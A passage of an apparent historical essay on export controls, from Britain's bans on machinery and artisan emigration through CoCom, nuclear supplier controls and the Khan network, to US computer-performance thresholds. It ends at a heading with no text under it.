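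The water frame took longer to reproduce in America. Samuel Slater, who had trained in a Derbyshire mill that used Arkwright's system, decided to leave after reading in a newspaper that Pennsylvania had given a machine builder a £100 reward. He landed in New York in 1789 and went on to Rhode Island, where the merchant Moses Brown had machines that did not work properly. Slater carried no drawings and rebuilt the machines from memory with the help of local craftsmen. By the end of 1790 they were spinning by water power at Pawtucket, nearly twenty years after Arkwright opened his first water-powered mill. War and American independence account for some of that gap, but Philadelphia had also been trying for years to do the same with public money, without success.

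In about 1798 William Cockerill, a Lancashire mechanic, moved to Verviers, a wool town in what is now Belgium, and his sons joined him. English woollen manufacturers had been using comparable machines for fifteen or twenty years. In 1807 Cockerill opened a workshop in Liège to build carding and spinning machines for sale. The region was then part of France, and Napoleon's blockade of British goods kept his English competitors out. His firm weakened the British ban more than a single smuggled machine could, because it gave continental mill owners a supplier outside British law.

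Francis Cabot Lowell, a Boston merchant, toured British mills in 1810 and 1811 and came home with the design of the power loom. Jeremy counts this among the most effective espionage of the period. Lowell relied on Paul Moody, a skilled American mechanic, to build a working machine, and their mill at Waltham, Massachusetts, was weaving by power by about 1814. The real gap between the two countries was much shorter than the almost thirty years since the first British power loom patent in 1785, because early power looms worked badly and British mills were still only starting to install them in large numbers at that point.

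Jeremy concludes in *The Invention and Diffusion of New Technology in the Global Cotton Industry* that cotton technology spread between Britain, France and the United States largely through migrant artisans. Harris traced only about 1,000 British artisans and manufacturers who moved to France between 1710 and 1800, or about eleven a year. A ban that stopped nine in ten emigrants might still have failed if someone with Slater's skills was among the rest.

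### Whether drawings were enough

In 1783 someone sent a spinning mule from England to Philadelphia. The mule combined features of the jenny and the water frame and was the most advanced spinning machine of its day. Joseph Hague, who had built the city's first known jenny, could not put it together. He failed despite long practice with a related machine and having the mule itself, which was more informative than any engraving. Adams later thought that American workmen could copy the forbidden tools from the engravings in a French encyclopaedia, but Hague's failure had already given him some reason for doubt.

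William Pollard, also of Philadelphia, got further in 1790 with a version of Arkwright's water frame. His design included two later English improvements that wound the thread more quickly. But it apparently had only two pairs of rollers, where Arkwright's had four, so it could not stretch the cotton nearly as far. Pollard evidently had good information about some parts of the machine but poor information about the rollers, which mattered most.

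Two parliamentary committees took evidence on the question in 1824 and 1825, and the experts disagreed. The London engineers, led by Henry Maudslay, said the French needed only drawings from an encyclopaedia to copy the latest machines. Manufacturers from Manchester, Glasgow and Norfolk replied that a copier needed a full-size machine, not just a scale model. William Fairbairn, a Manchester engineer, said the French already had English machines and had "failed in setting them to work". Jeremy points out that the London engineers had built hardly any textile machinery. Maudslay had also developed precision tools for cutting metal, and he probably overestimated what foreigners could do without them.

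Jeremy reconciles the two positions by dividing technology transfer into stages. When a country first takes up a technology, it needs someone who already knows how to work it. Once it has its own mechanics and a working industry, it can learn about improvements from drawings, models and single machines. He thinks the cotton industries of Britain's rivals were reaching this later stage by the 1820s. If he is right, Britain had most to gain from stopping workers from leaving in the eighteenth century, and the case for doing so was already weakening by the time Parliament debated the matter properly.

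Ironmaking was still at the earlier stage. Puddling, the British method of refining iron with coal, depended on a worker stirring molten metal in a furnace and judging its condition by eye and feel. Georges Dufaud, a French ironmaster, visited the largest ironworks in Wales in 1817, when British ironmaking was perhaps 35 years ahead of French. From 1820 he brought over about fifty British workers, mostly puddlers, although their emigration was still illegal. He resented their cost, but later in the decade he told a French government inquiry that his lower-paid French workers lost him money because they burned more fuel and wasted more iron. He had hired the French workers at 22 to 25, and he expected skill equal to that of the British only from their children, who would grow up with the work. Even with his own furnaces and skilled workers to teach the process, he thought this tacit knowledge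 would take a generation to acquire.

### Freeing the workers and licensing the machines

Parliament legalised the emigration of skilled workers on 21 June 1824, on the advice of a committee that Hume had pressed for. Hume argued mainly that the ban was unfair, because a rich man could take his fortune to France and spend it there, while a poor man whose only property was his skill could not take it where it would earn most. The committee left machinery for further inquiry, and reported in 1825 that machinery exports should in principle be free too, but that the government should keep its power to refuse exports likely to harm British manufacturers until Parliament changed the law.

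Britain now allowed skilled workers to emigrate but still restricted the export of machines. Hume said it would be wiser to export the machines and keep the workmen. The manufacturers' position had some logic, however. Several specialised trades in Manchester now shared the work of building a textile machine, so one emigrant no longer knew how to do all of it, while a competent workshop that obtained a complete machine could still see exactly what to copy.

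The Board of Trade had already been allowing some machine exports. Huskisson admitted in February 1825 that he had allowed exports of hydraulic presses and other articles on authority that was "perhaps not strictly legal". Four months later, according to Hansard, he doubted whether the Board should have a formal power to decide. He said it would receive a flood of applications and find many of them almost impossible to judge, but it was given the power anyway.

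He then needed a rule that officials could apply. He told the Commons in 1826 that the Board would allow bulky machines that contained a lot of raw material, and would hold back recent ones whose value lay in clever mechanism. This was a reasonable attempt to distinguish material from design, but in practice officials went by size, and ingenious machines got through if they were heavy enough. Tennent understood that officials passed machines driven by a screw an inch and a half thick. Steam engines needed no licence. Machines that prepared fibres for spinning could be exported with one, but the Board generally refused to license machines for the later stages. A foreign mill owner who had legally bought the preparatory machines therefore had a strong reason to smuggle the rest.

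Tools were the largest gap in the controls. Apart from a short list of banned items, anyone could export a tool freely, and by the 1830s the word covered planing machines up to thirty feet long and lathes that finished in hours what had taken a man with a file several weeks. Tennent described one "tool" that made the wire-toothed cards used in spinning. It cut the wire, bent it, pierced the leather and set the teeth, 300 times a minute, and one boy could look after two or three of them. The Board was withholding textile machines while letting foreigners buy the equipment to make them. One respected machine maker estimated that each year's exports of tools would equip eight or ten of the country's largest machine works.

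Jeremy counted 2,098 licence applications made between 1825 and 1843, many of them for textile machines going to Europe. The Board refused about a tenth. It readily licensed exports to places that posed no competitive threat, such as Egypt and India, and was stricter about Europe and the United States. As with chip licences today, the refusal rate leaves out exporters who expected a refusal and never applied. Other exporters applied only out of politeness. One told the licensing official that the Board's decision made no difference to him, because the machine would leave the country within 24 hours.

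Recorded exports of machinery rose from £60,028 in 1831 to £387,096 in 1840. Those to continental Europe, the market that worried manufacturers most, rose thirteenfold, from £19,255 to £253,177.

### Mill owners against machine makers

Textile manufacturers were the main supporters of the ban. Petitioners from Nottingham argued in June 1825 that British manufacturers owed their advantage to sole possession of the machinery. If machines could be exported, the petitioners said, they would have to become "citizens of the world" and follow them. Others expected the Continent to follow the example of Scotland, whose first cotton spinners had bought all their machines from Lancashire but soon learned to build their own. Manufacturers also feared for their own supply. In 1825 the machine works had eighteen months of orders waiting, and foreign buyers would have lengthened the queue and raised prices.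 Manufacturers also complained that British tariffs on imported grain made food, and therefore labour, more expensive than on the Continent, so they needed to keep their advantage in machinery.

These restrictions hurt the machine makers. An inventor who patented a banned machine abroad could not legally supply it from Britain, so he had to open a factory overseas or sell the patent to a foreigner for a share of the profits. The buyer would then need drawings and probably a smuggled model. Either way, the inventor had to export the knowledge that the law was supposed to protect, and foreign workers got the jobs.

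In 1832 Charles Babbage, the mathematician who designed early mechanical computers, argued that Parliament was sacrificing the people who made machines for the imagined benefit of those who used them. He said the makers were more skilled and better paid than the users, and that their numbers would grow if exports were free. He also doubted that the users needed protection, because a good machine was of limited use without a well-run factory. A foreigner might copy an improvement two or three years after its first use, but by then the British manufacturer would have recovered much of its cost and could cut his prices.

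Free export would shorten those two or three years, but Babbage argued that a machine maker would offer a new design first to nearby customers whom he knew and trusted. London makers already charged foreigners 5 to 25 per cent extra, partly because a workman sent to install a complicated machine might receive an offer to stay. Babbage's argument is persuasive for years when British orders filled the workshops, but in a slump, a maker with idle workers would have sold his newest design to anyone who could pay. His whole case also depends on British machines continuing to improve quickly. If progress had slowed, foreigners with British machines and lower wages would have caught up, much as the Nottingham petitioners feared.

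Huskisson sympathised with repeal but would not force it on anxious manufacturers. Hansard records that in December 1826 he postponed it again because thousands of people were out of work. By 1841 manufacturers were less alarmed. British linen spinners had accepted repeal in 1839 and 1840, when they hoped it might persuade France not to tax their yarn. A Nottingham witness admitted to a new Commons committee that he would not object to exporting machinery if trade in general were free, and The Spectator pointed out that a 30 per cent tariff protected Nottingham's own manufacturers. The committee recommended treating machinery like any other British product. William Gladstone, by then president of the Board of Trade, got the repeal through Parliament in August 1843.

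### Whether the ban delayed Britain's rivals

The ban raised costs for foreigners. Tennent described a new flax mill at Ghent that had cost about £8 per spindle, while a Belfast mill with better machinery would have cost £4 10s to £5. Buyers also paid smugglers a large premium for British machines, which they would not have done if they could have got equally good ones at home.

But machinery was a small part of the price of cloth. In the repeal debate of August 1843, recorded in Hansard, one speaker cited an estimate from the ban's supporters that machinery made up no more than 5 per cent of the value of the goods. He reckoned that, after import duties, repeal would save a foreign manufacturer 5 to 10 per cent on machines, and therefore a quarter to a half of one per cent on the finished goods. He was arguing for repeal and chose a low saving. But even with the Ghent figures, where machinery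 cost 60 to 80 per cent more than in Belfast, the same calculation gives only 3 to 4 per cent, which a foreign spinner with cheaper labour could bear.

It is harder to measure how much the ban delayed foreign industry, because the strictest enforcement coincided with the wars against France, which would have disrupted the movement of people and machines under any law. Foreign mill owners also had less capital and paid more for coal and iron. The ban was probably most effective before about 1807, when the Board of Trade was still making some effort to enforce it and a rival starting from nothing needed experienced people. Fear of prison must have deterred some recruiters then, and each mechanic who stayed in Britain could have set a foreign industry back several years. However, nobody can count the people who never left, and Slater, Cockerill and the workers Holker recruited were enough to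 start the industries that the law was meant to prevent.

After 1825 the case for the ban is much weaker. It probably delayed a determined buyer by months rather than years, since he could hire mechanics legally, buy tools legally and pay a smuggler for the rest. The machine makers lost sales and patent income, but the losses were not ruinous, as their recorded exports grew more than sixfold in nine years. Their more serious loss was that customers abroad learned to do without them. Tennent believed that the ban had spurred foreigners to build their own machines. In 1840 he visited a machine works in Hamburg whose director, workmen, tools, models, iron and coal were all English. In Berlin he saw rooms full of the latest English textile machines, some of which German engineers had improved by combining patents that belonged to different owners in England.

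By 1841 France, Belgium, Switzerland, Prussia, Saxony, Austria, Russia and the United States all had machine works, and some could sell machines for less than smuggled British ones. Even if Britain had stopped all textile machinery from leaving its ports, buyers could by then have got it elsewhere, unless those countries had agreed to withhold it too.

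## Embargoes that depend on other suppliers: CoCom and nuclear exports

If a country refuses to sell a machine that the buyer can order from someone else, it loses the sale and delays the buyer by only a few months. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, quote a former head of BIS who compared unilateral export controls to "damming half the river".

Suppliers can agree that a sale is dangerous and still find it hard to refuse it together. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a sale by one of seven allied countries earns the seller 10 and harms the security of all seven by 4 each. Together the allies lose 28 to gain 10, so they would all do better if nobody sold. But the seller bears only 4 of the harm, so it gains 6 overall. If it expects another ally to sell anyway, it will suffer the harm either way and might as well take the 10. Each supplier therefore needs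 some assurance that the others are refusing too, which CoCom tried to provide for 45 years.

### An agreement without a treaty

CoCom started work on 1 January 1950 with seven members: the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. By 1953 it had fifteen, including West Germany and Japan. It had no treaty, and its members may never have written down even their basic understanding, according to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 study by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress. Secrecy helped keep governments in the group, because a public agreement might have forced some of them to leave, through opposition at home or conflict with their own laws. In 1979, West German officials still believed CoCom would collapse if national parliaments had to ratify it.

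CoCom's members agreed on three lists, covering weapons, nuclear items and dual-use industrial goods. Almost all the arguments were about the industrial list, which had three levels. Members needed the group's permission to sell the most sensitive goods. They could sell goods on the second level up to a fixed quantity, and goods on the third if they monitored how the buyer used them and reported the sale. Each government enforced the lists through its own laws, since CoCom could not punish anyone.

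A CoCom member that wanted to sell an embargoed item could ask for an exception at a weekly meeting in Paris, where every other member had to agree. The rules allowed 18 days for an answer and a two-week extension, and the United States missed these deadlines more often than any other member. A government could go ahead after a refusal by declaring that its national interest required the sale, but a State Department official counted only about a dozen such declarations in thirty years. More often, governments kept an awkward case away from the committee and settled it privately with one another.

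*Hard Then, Harder Now* puts the exceptions in the thousands a year during the détente of the 1970s. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* gives lower figures. CoCom approved 1,243 exceptions in 1974, a peak of 1,646 in 1975, and between about 840 and 1,040 in each of the next three years. In 1977 it rejected only 31 of 1,087 requests, and the United States had objected to 30 of those 31. American companies also accounted for about half of the approved exceptions, many of them for computers, in which they led the world. Allied officials therefore had some reason to be irritated by American strictness.

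American aid held CoCom together at first. In 1949 Western Europe received almost $6.3 billion from the United States, while its trade with Eastern Europe totaled about $1.8 billion. In the Battle Act of 1951, the United States threatened to end aid to any country that shipped embargoed goods to the communist states, though no president ever did so. By 1955 Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe was worth more than the American aid.

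CoCom outlasted the aid because its members had other uses for it. Japan could cite CoCom's list when refusing Soviet or Chinese requests for goods it preferred not to sell. Some West German officials valued CoCom as a check on the Japanese because they thought the Japanese felt little threat from Eastern Europe. The members also had a military reason to cooperate. In the early 1950s NATO chose to offset its smaller forces with better technology, and the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) argues that this choice committed the alliance to controlling exports.

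CoCom members suspected one another of using security as an excuse to protect their own trade. French officials complained that a country that didn't make a product would block its allies' sales of it until it could. American executives believed that French, Japanese and West German companies evaded the rules, but had little evidence beyond anecdotes. Sweden and Switzerland, which made some of the listed goods, stayed outside CoCom and cooperated with it informally and somewhat unpredictably.

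### The Bucy report and manufacturing know-how

The Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976) argued that the United States and its allies were protecting the wrong things, because design and manufacturing know-how mattered far more than finished products. It became known as the Bucy report after J. Fred Bucy, an executive at the chipmaker Texas Instruments, who chaired the Pentagon task force that produced it. Separate groups of specialists studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and semiconductors, and all reached the same conclusion about know-how. Someone who buys a product gets what that product can do, but someone who learns to make it can go on to make better ones, and the seller cannot take the knowledge back.

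The specialists ranked 17 ways of passing on technology. Turnkey factories, which the seller builds, equips and hands over ready to run, came first, followed by licences that came with extensive teaching. Sales of products without operating and maintenance data ranked near the bottom, just above sales brochures and trade exhibitions. The task force called its ranking arbitrary, but the four groups had largely agreed on it. The groups also found that taking a product apart rarely revealed how its maker currently produced it. Joseph Hague had the same difficulty with his spinning mule in Philadelphia.

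Some machines still needed strict control. The task force described "keystone" equipment, the one specialised machine that completes an otherwise general-purpose production line. Computer-controlled machine tools and test equipment were often keystone equipment.

The report also recommended when to release a technology. If both countries were improving it step by step, the gap would narrow whatever officials did, so they should release it once it would no longer save the other side much time. If the American lead came from a breakthrough, officials should withhold every key part of the breakthrough, because few people understood it yet and it would spread slowly.

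The Defense Science Board wanted to drop most controls on products so that officials could concentrate on the few dangerous transfers. It also had little faith in buyers' promises about civilian use, and proposed denying further know-how to any CoCom member that leaked a critical technology. But its approach helped lengthen the American lists, because civilian and military factories use much of the same know-how. Know-how is also harder to police than machinery. Some CoCom members had no legal power to control technical data, and an American engineer advising a factory in Eastern Europe might not realise that export law applied to the advice.

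### What Farewell revealed

American officials suspected that the Soviet Union was collecting Western technology on a large scale, but they had little proof until 1981. That year French intelligence recruited Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel it code-named Farewell, and he supplied photographs of 4,000 KGB documents about the effort. President Mitterrand told President Reagan about him that summer, according to *Duping the Soviets* (Weiss, 1996).

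*Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (Office of the Secretary of Defense, 1985) describes two Soviet programmes. One supplied weapons designers with single items to study and copy. The designers sent requests to the Military Industrial Commission, which coordinated the arms industries, set a budget for each request and assigned it to the KGB, military intelligence or another collector. The collectors obtained one requested item, an American machine for testing memory chips, and by the Pentagon's account Soviet engineers saved several hundred man-years of work by copying its design. The other programme bought production equipment in quantity, often through intermediaries. From the early 1970s to the early 1980s, the Soviet Union acquired more than 2,500 pieces of Western equipment for making microelectronics.

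In the early 1980s the commission issued more than 3,500 requests a year, and its collectors satisfied about a third of them. A lot of technology leaked, but Soviet designers still went without most of what they wanted, even though the commission had set aside about half a billion roubles a year to pay for it. The Office of the Secretary of Defense also reported that Western technology benefited more than 5,000 Soviet military projects a year. That figure probably came from the Soviet ministries' own assessments, which would make it less reliable, because a ministry that had asked for an expensive item had little reason to call it useless.

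Western intelligence services also learned from the documents what Soviet buyers were looking for. In some cases the United States let the buyers acquire what they wanted, but in the form of faulty designs or sabotaged equipment.

### The sale by Toshiba and Kongsberg

In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, supplied the computers that controlled them. A Leningrad shipyard used the machines to make quieter propellers, which made Soviet submarines harder for NATO to track. According to Galeev and Sastry, the exports got past both governments because Japan's trade ministry registered the machines as older models that CoCom did not restrict, and Norway's trade ministry listed Kongsberg's share as spare parts for a civilian plant. The suppliers kept adjusting the software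 at the Soviet site until 1984, so the buyers got both keystone equipment and the continuing help that the Bucy report had warned about.

Toshiba Machine had refused earlier Soviet requests but reconsidered after learning that French companies were selling similar equipment in breach of CoCom rules. The French government later defended those sales, saying that the machines were only "slightly above" CoCom's limits and that CoCom did not work very well anyway. Toshiba Machine may simply have wanted the money, but once its managers believed that a competitor was supplying the shipyards, they could tell themselves that refusing would not make anyone safer.

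The affair became public in 1987, and members of Congress smashed Toshiba radios with hammers on the Capitol steps. *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* (Marks, 2023) reports an estimate that the Pentagon might need to spend up to $8 billion on new ways of tracking submarines. That figure probably overstates the machines' effect, because the Soviet navy had been making its submarines quieter since the 1970s. A 1988 law barred Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg from exporting to the United States for three years, and barred them and the parent company from US government contracts for the same period. (The ban did not cover all Toshiba products, contrary to Galeev and Sastry.) In January 1988 CoCom's members agreed to enforce the rules more strictly and to keep shortening the list, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Allies to Tighten Export Controls*.

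### The pipeline quarrel of 1982

The worst dispute among the allies was over equipment that CoCom permitted. Western European countries wanted Siberian gas, and their companies had contracts to supply equipment for the pipeline that would carry it, some of it based on American designs. After Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan banned American companies from supplying the project. In June 1982 he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies making American designs under licence. Today's Foreign Direct Product Rule works in much the same way.

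European governments told their companies to honour their contracts despite the ban. Margaret Thatcher, who was usually close to Reagan, complained that "we have been deeply wounded by a friend". France's foreign minister thought the dispute might be the beginning of the end of the alliance. Reagan lifted the ban in November. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, it had barely affected the Soviet Union.

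The allies had agreed to keep military technology from Moscow, but Washington was now using export controls to punish Moscow for events in Poland, which they had never agreed to do. A few years later, several people in allied countries told a visiting National Academies panel that Western controls could work only if the allies trusted each other, and that American restrictions on trade between allies sent the wrong signal. The quarrel did not break up CoCom, whose members still agreed about goods with a clear military use. They held high-level meetings in 1983 and 1985, and according to the National Academies, some of them tightened their licensing and enforcement afterwards.

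### Estimates of the delay

In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's work on export controls and had served on Bucy's task force, estimated that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. This was an informed judgement, and the two to five years was the whole lead, with the controls accounting for only part of it.

The Pentagon later used the Farewell documents to estimate that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. This is hard to reconcile with Mountain's figure, since it implies a lead of about nine years in 1978. The two estimates may have measured different things. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) put the American lead in computing at three years or more for internal memory but over ten for high-performance magnetic storage,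 so any single figure depends heavily on which technologies it includes.

By the Pentagon's numbers, the Soviet Union was 11 years behind in 1975 and five years behind in 1985, so it advanced from the American level of 1964 to that of 1980, covering sixteen years of American progress in ten. Soviet engineers' own work must explain some of this, but if leaked technology explains even half of the six-year narrowing, a tighter embargo would have preserved about three more years of the American lead.

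Pentagon studies estimated that the Soviet military would save $500 million to $1 billion a year if it could get the technology it was denied, and that the United States would have to spend an extra $7.3 billion to $14.6 billion to keep up. A National Academy of Sciences committee cited these studies, according to *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds* (Los Angeles Times, 1987). The American figure is exactly 14.6 times the Soviet one at both ends of the range. Someone seems to have multiplied the Soviet saving by a fixed number, so the accuracy of the American estimate depends on that number.

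Philip Hanson, an economist who studied Soviet imports of Western technology, was more cautious. He wrote in 1981 that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities because it helped to delay Soviet progress. A much firmer conclusion is difficult to draw because nobody could observe a Soviet Union free to buy whatever it wanted.

### Whether the Soviet Union could use what it obtained

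In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno argue that the Soviet economy held the country back more than CoCom did. Soviet factory managers risked missing their output quotas if they installed unfamiliar equipment, and they had no competitors to fear if they kept the old. Those who did want new equipment had trouble getting parts, because factories in different industries had few direct dealings with each other. Copying was also so slow that Western companies had moved on by the time Soviet engineers reproduced a Western plant. At one chemical plant, the managers made British suppliers replace the instruction "open valve A" with one telling the operator to use both hands and turn the valve three times anticlockwise.

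*U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China* (Levin, Hsu and Cho, 2023) makes a similar argument from timing. The United States relaxed its controls in 1969 and tightened them about ten years later, but the gap did not close in between. The paper concludes that Soviet institutions explain the gap better than the controls do. However, the Pentagon's figures show the gap shrinking by about half from the mid-1970s, which weakens this evidence.

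The Soviet state also wasted some of what it acquired. Galeev and Sastry found from Soviet archives that a truck factory, military plants, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee might all pursue the same IBM computer. They nevertheless conclude that CoCom worked "for all intents and purposes". Marks goes further, crediting export controls with a critical part in winning the Cold War, helped by the Soviet bloc's choice to trade little with the West. As evidence, he says that visitors to Russia after 1989 found a society that looked like America in the early 1950s. That shows how far behind Russia was, but a badly run economy would have had the same result without any embargo.

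The absorption argument is weakest for the military, which had first claim on money, equipment and talented engineers. Bucy's task force had considered the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe well able to absorb the technologies it studied, and by 1985 the Office of the Secretary of Defense said that earlier assessments had underestimated this ability. According to a 1983 American intelligence estimate, released in the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*, the use of Western technology was a major factor in Soviet advances in microelectronics and computers. These agencies had a professional interest in emphasizing the threat, but they also examined particular weapons and chips, whereas the accounts that are pessimistic about absorption mostly describe civilian industry.

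Soviet industry's difficulty in building on imported technology may even have made the embargo more effective. A country that can learn from one smuggled machine and build the next generation itself only has to evade the controls once. The Soviet Union often had to acquire each new generation from abroad, which gave CoCom many chances to stop or delay it. The Soviet economic system probably explains most of the general technology gap, as Lind and Mastanduno argue, but CoCom plausibly added a few years to the gap in military electronics.

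### Why nuclear suppliers have an easier task

A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and getting the material is usually harder than designing the bomb. Natural uranium contains 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power stations need 3 to 5 per cent, and weapons usually use about 90. Uranium's isotopes are almost identical chemically and differ in weight by little more than 1 per cent, so enrichment takes a large plant, nowadays with thousands of centrifuges. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel, and a reprocessing plant has to separate it behind heavy shielding.

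In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which the Takshashila Institution cites as an example of controls that follow a failure instead of anticipating it. Like CoCom, the group works by consensus and has no treaty of its own, and each government licenses its own exporters. Its lists cover nuclear material, reactors, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and, since 1992, dual-use goods such as special steels and vacuum equipment. Members tell each other which dual-use sales they have refused and are expected to consult before approving a sale that another member has refused. This makes it less likely that a company denied a license will lose the order to a company in an allied country.

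Few countries or companies can build an enrichment plant, and few customers have a legitimate reason to want one, so an order attracts attention. Suppliers can also meet a civilian need without handing over the technology, by selling enriched fuel to a country with a nuclear power station. A computer manufacturer in the 1970s could not make a similar offer to a Soviet factory that wanted its own computer. Nuclear exporters also give up less money when they refuse, because enrichment plants rarely sell, whereas CoCom asked its members to turn down ordinary business in machine tools and electronics.

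### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan's career shows that the Takshashila Institution overstates the effectiveness of nuclear controls. The institution uses them as its example of maximum effectiveness, where suppliers control the supply chain, cooperate closely and can completely isolate a target. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German enrichment company. He went home in December 1975 with centrifuge designs and the names of companies that made the parts. Pakistan then bought components and materials from European firms a few at a time, so officials saw only separate pieces. Many of these items were not on any control list, or fell just short of the listed specifications.

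From the late 1980s Khan and his associates became suppliers themselves, selling centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya through middlemen in Europe, trading companies in Dubai and a factory in Malaysia that made parts. Libya ordered thousands of centrifuges and also received plans for a nuclear weapon. Supplier governments could not stop this by agreeing on a list of controlled goods, because the network placed its orders in places that licensing officials were not monitoring. Intelligence services eventually infiltrated the network. In October 2003 the authorities stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which gave up its weapons programme two months later. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004.

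Libya tried for about thirty years to get nuclear weapons and bought the most complete package A. Q. Khan's network ever sold, but it never ran a working enrichment plant. Pakistan started with much less and succeeded. It had Khan, who knew how the centrifuges worked, and other engineers who could make bought parts work together.

### Treaties, inspections and guarantees

Most countries without nuclear weapons have never made a serious attempt to build them, so supply controls cannot explain much of their restraint. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, commits members without nuclear weapons not to acquire them and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which make it harder to divert material in secret. Security guarantees, such as the American promise to defend South Korea, give a government less reason to want its own weapons.

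| Country | Route to weapons material | Result | Other influences |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Reprocessing plant ordered from France | Order cancelled in 1976 | American alliance, and pressure that put it in question |
| Pakistan | Stolen centrifuge designs and parts bought abroad | Tests in 1998 | Rivalry with India; never joined the treaty |
| South Africa | Enrichment process developed largely at home | Built six bombs, then dismantled them | End of a regional war and political change at home |
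| Iraq | Secret enrichment with much equipment bought abroad | No weapon; inspectors dismantled the programme after 1991 | Defeat in the Gulf War |
| Libya | Package from the Khan network | No working plant; gave up in 2003 | Sanctions, negotiations and the seized ship |
| North Korea | Plutonium from a reactor it built itself | Test in 2006 | Left the treaty in 2003 |

These influences often worked together. Under American pressure, South Korea cancelled the contract for its reprocessing plant in January 1976. France had left that decision to Seoul, and Washington had leverage because South Korea depended on American protection. A supply control alone might only have sent South Korea to another seller. Iraq had joined the treaty and admitted inspectors, but they visited the sites it declared while it worked on enrichment elsewhere. Much of its equipment came from Western companies. The treaty,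 the inspections and the supply controls all failed to stop this work before a war interrupted it.

Supply controls had their clearest effect on countries that kept trying to build a weapon despite other pressures. Pakistan took roughly a decade after Khan's return to become able to build one, even with good designs and a list of suppliers. Ordinary engineering accounted for part of that time, but having to buy parts secretly and make what it could not buy must have added years. South Africa and North Korea relied less on imports to build their weapons, so refusing them equipment had less effect. Supply controls seem to have delayed determined governments, and the value of the delay depended on whether diplomacy, a new government or a security guarantee led the country to change course before it succeeded.

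### What keeps suppliers together

Suppliers cooperate most easily on an embargo when they fear the same thing. The Soviet Union threatened most CoCom members directly, and few nuclear exporters want more countries to have nuclear weapons. Today the governments whose companies supply chip technology disagree about how much of a threat China is. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, the Netherlands and Germany face no direct threat from China, while South Korea and Taiwan worry about provoking it.

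Suppliers must also be able to afford the sales they give up. Trade with the Soviet bloc was never more than about a tenth of CoCom members' total trade, but they still argued over it. China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and it can retaliate by withholding minerals their industries need.

A supplier group also lasts longer if its members keep to the purpose they agreed on. Granting a thousand exceptions a year strained CoCom less than an American attempt to use it to punish Moscow over Poland. Members also need to see that the others are refusing to sell at the same time and under the same rules. CoCom's decisions applied to all members at once, but the United States has negotiated its chip controls with individual governments, including the Dutch and the Japanese, and Chinese companies have used the gaps between announcements to stockpile equipment.

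The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996 as CoCom's formal successor, cannot fill those gaps. Its roughly forty members have agreed on a control list, but the arrangement does not target specific countries, and each government decides on its own exports. Russia is a member and has obstructed updates to the list, which require every member's agreement.

Marks therefore wants the United States to organise a new CoCom with effective enforcement. Lind and Mastanduno advise against it because they think a formal body would force countries to choose publicly between the United States and China, and some, such as South Korea, might decline to join. Washington would then have to threaten its own allies, as it did over the pipeline. CoCom's history supports their objection to a formal body, since even governments that feared the Soviet Union would not sign a treaty. But CoCom also met every week,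 and its members could question one another's sales before the goods were shipped. The chip suppliers could do the same without signing a treaty.

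## Deciding which chips to control

Governments that agree to withhold computers from a rival must tell exporters and customs officers which ones are covered. A list of model names stops working as soon as a manufacturer renames a product. Leaving the choice to officials' judgement works little better. Britain's Board of Trade tried to hold back machines with clever mechanisms but ended up judging them by size. Regulators therefore usually set a performance threshold and require a licence for computers above it. Exporters can check their own products against the threshold, and allied governments can apply it in the same way.

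If a product is improving quickly, ordinary goods pass a fixed performance threshold within a few years. Manufacturers also design products to fall just below the threshold, and buyers combine several permitted machines to do the work of a forbidden one.

### A limit that rose a thousandfold

In the 1990s the United States rated computers with a formula that estimated how many millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) their processors could perform. From 1992 any computer above 195 MTOPS needed an export licence, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a study for Congress (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006). The government raised the limit to 1,500 in 1994. In 1996 it set separate limits for a group of countries that included China, India and Russia, at 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones. It replaced both with a single limit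 of 28,000 in August 2000, then raised that to 85,000 in January 2001 and 190,000 in January 2002. From 1992 to 2002, the limit doubled about once a year.

Officials could hardly have left the limit unchanged. Engineers had designed the F-22 fighter on a supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS, and by 2004 a new desktop computer reached 6,000 to 12,000. When President Clinton raised the limit in 2001, he said he would rather end the controls altogether, since nobody had a meaningful way to measure the machines, but a 1997 law required him to keep the controls. While regulators were raising the main limit, they repeatedly overlooked an old figure of 500 MTOPS elsewhere in the regulations.

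The government may also have raised the limit too readily. It justified the 190,000 figure by predicting that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be widely available by early 2002. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), a report by the audit office of Congress, found that only Unisys was producing these servers when auditors contacted the ten companies that the government had named as makers. The Commerce Department had not studied foreign availability, and officials explained that the industry had already made its case informally. The department's data suggested that few buyers in the countries concerned wanted machines that powerful.

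### Building a supercomputer from smaller parts

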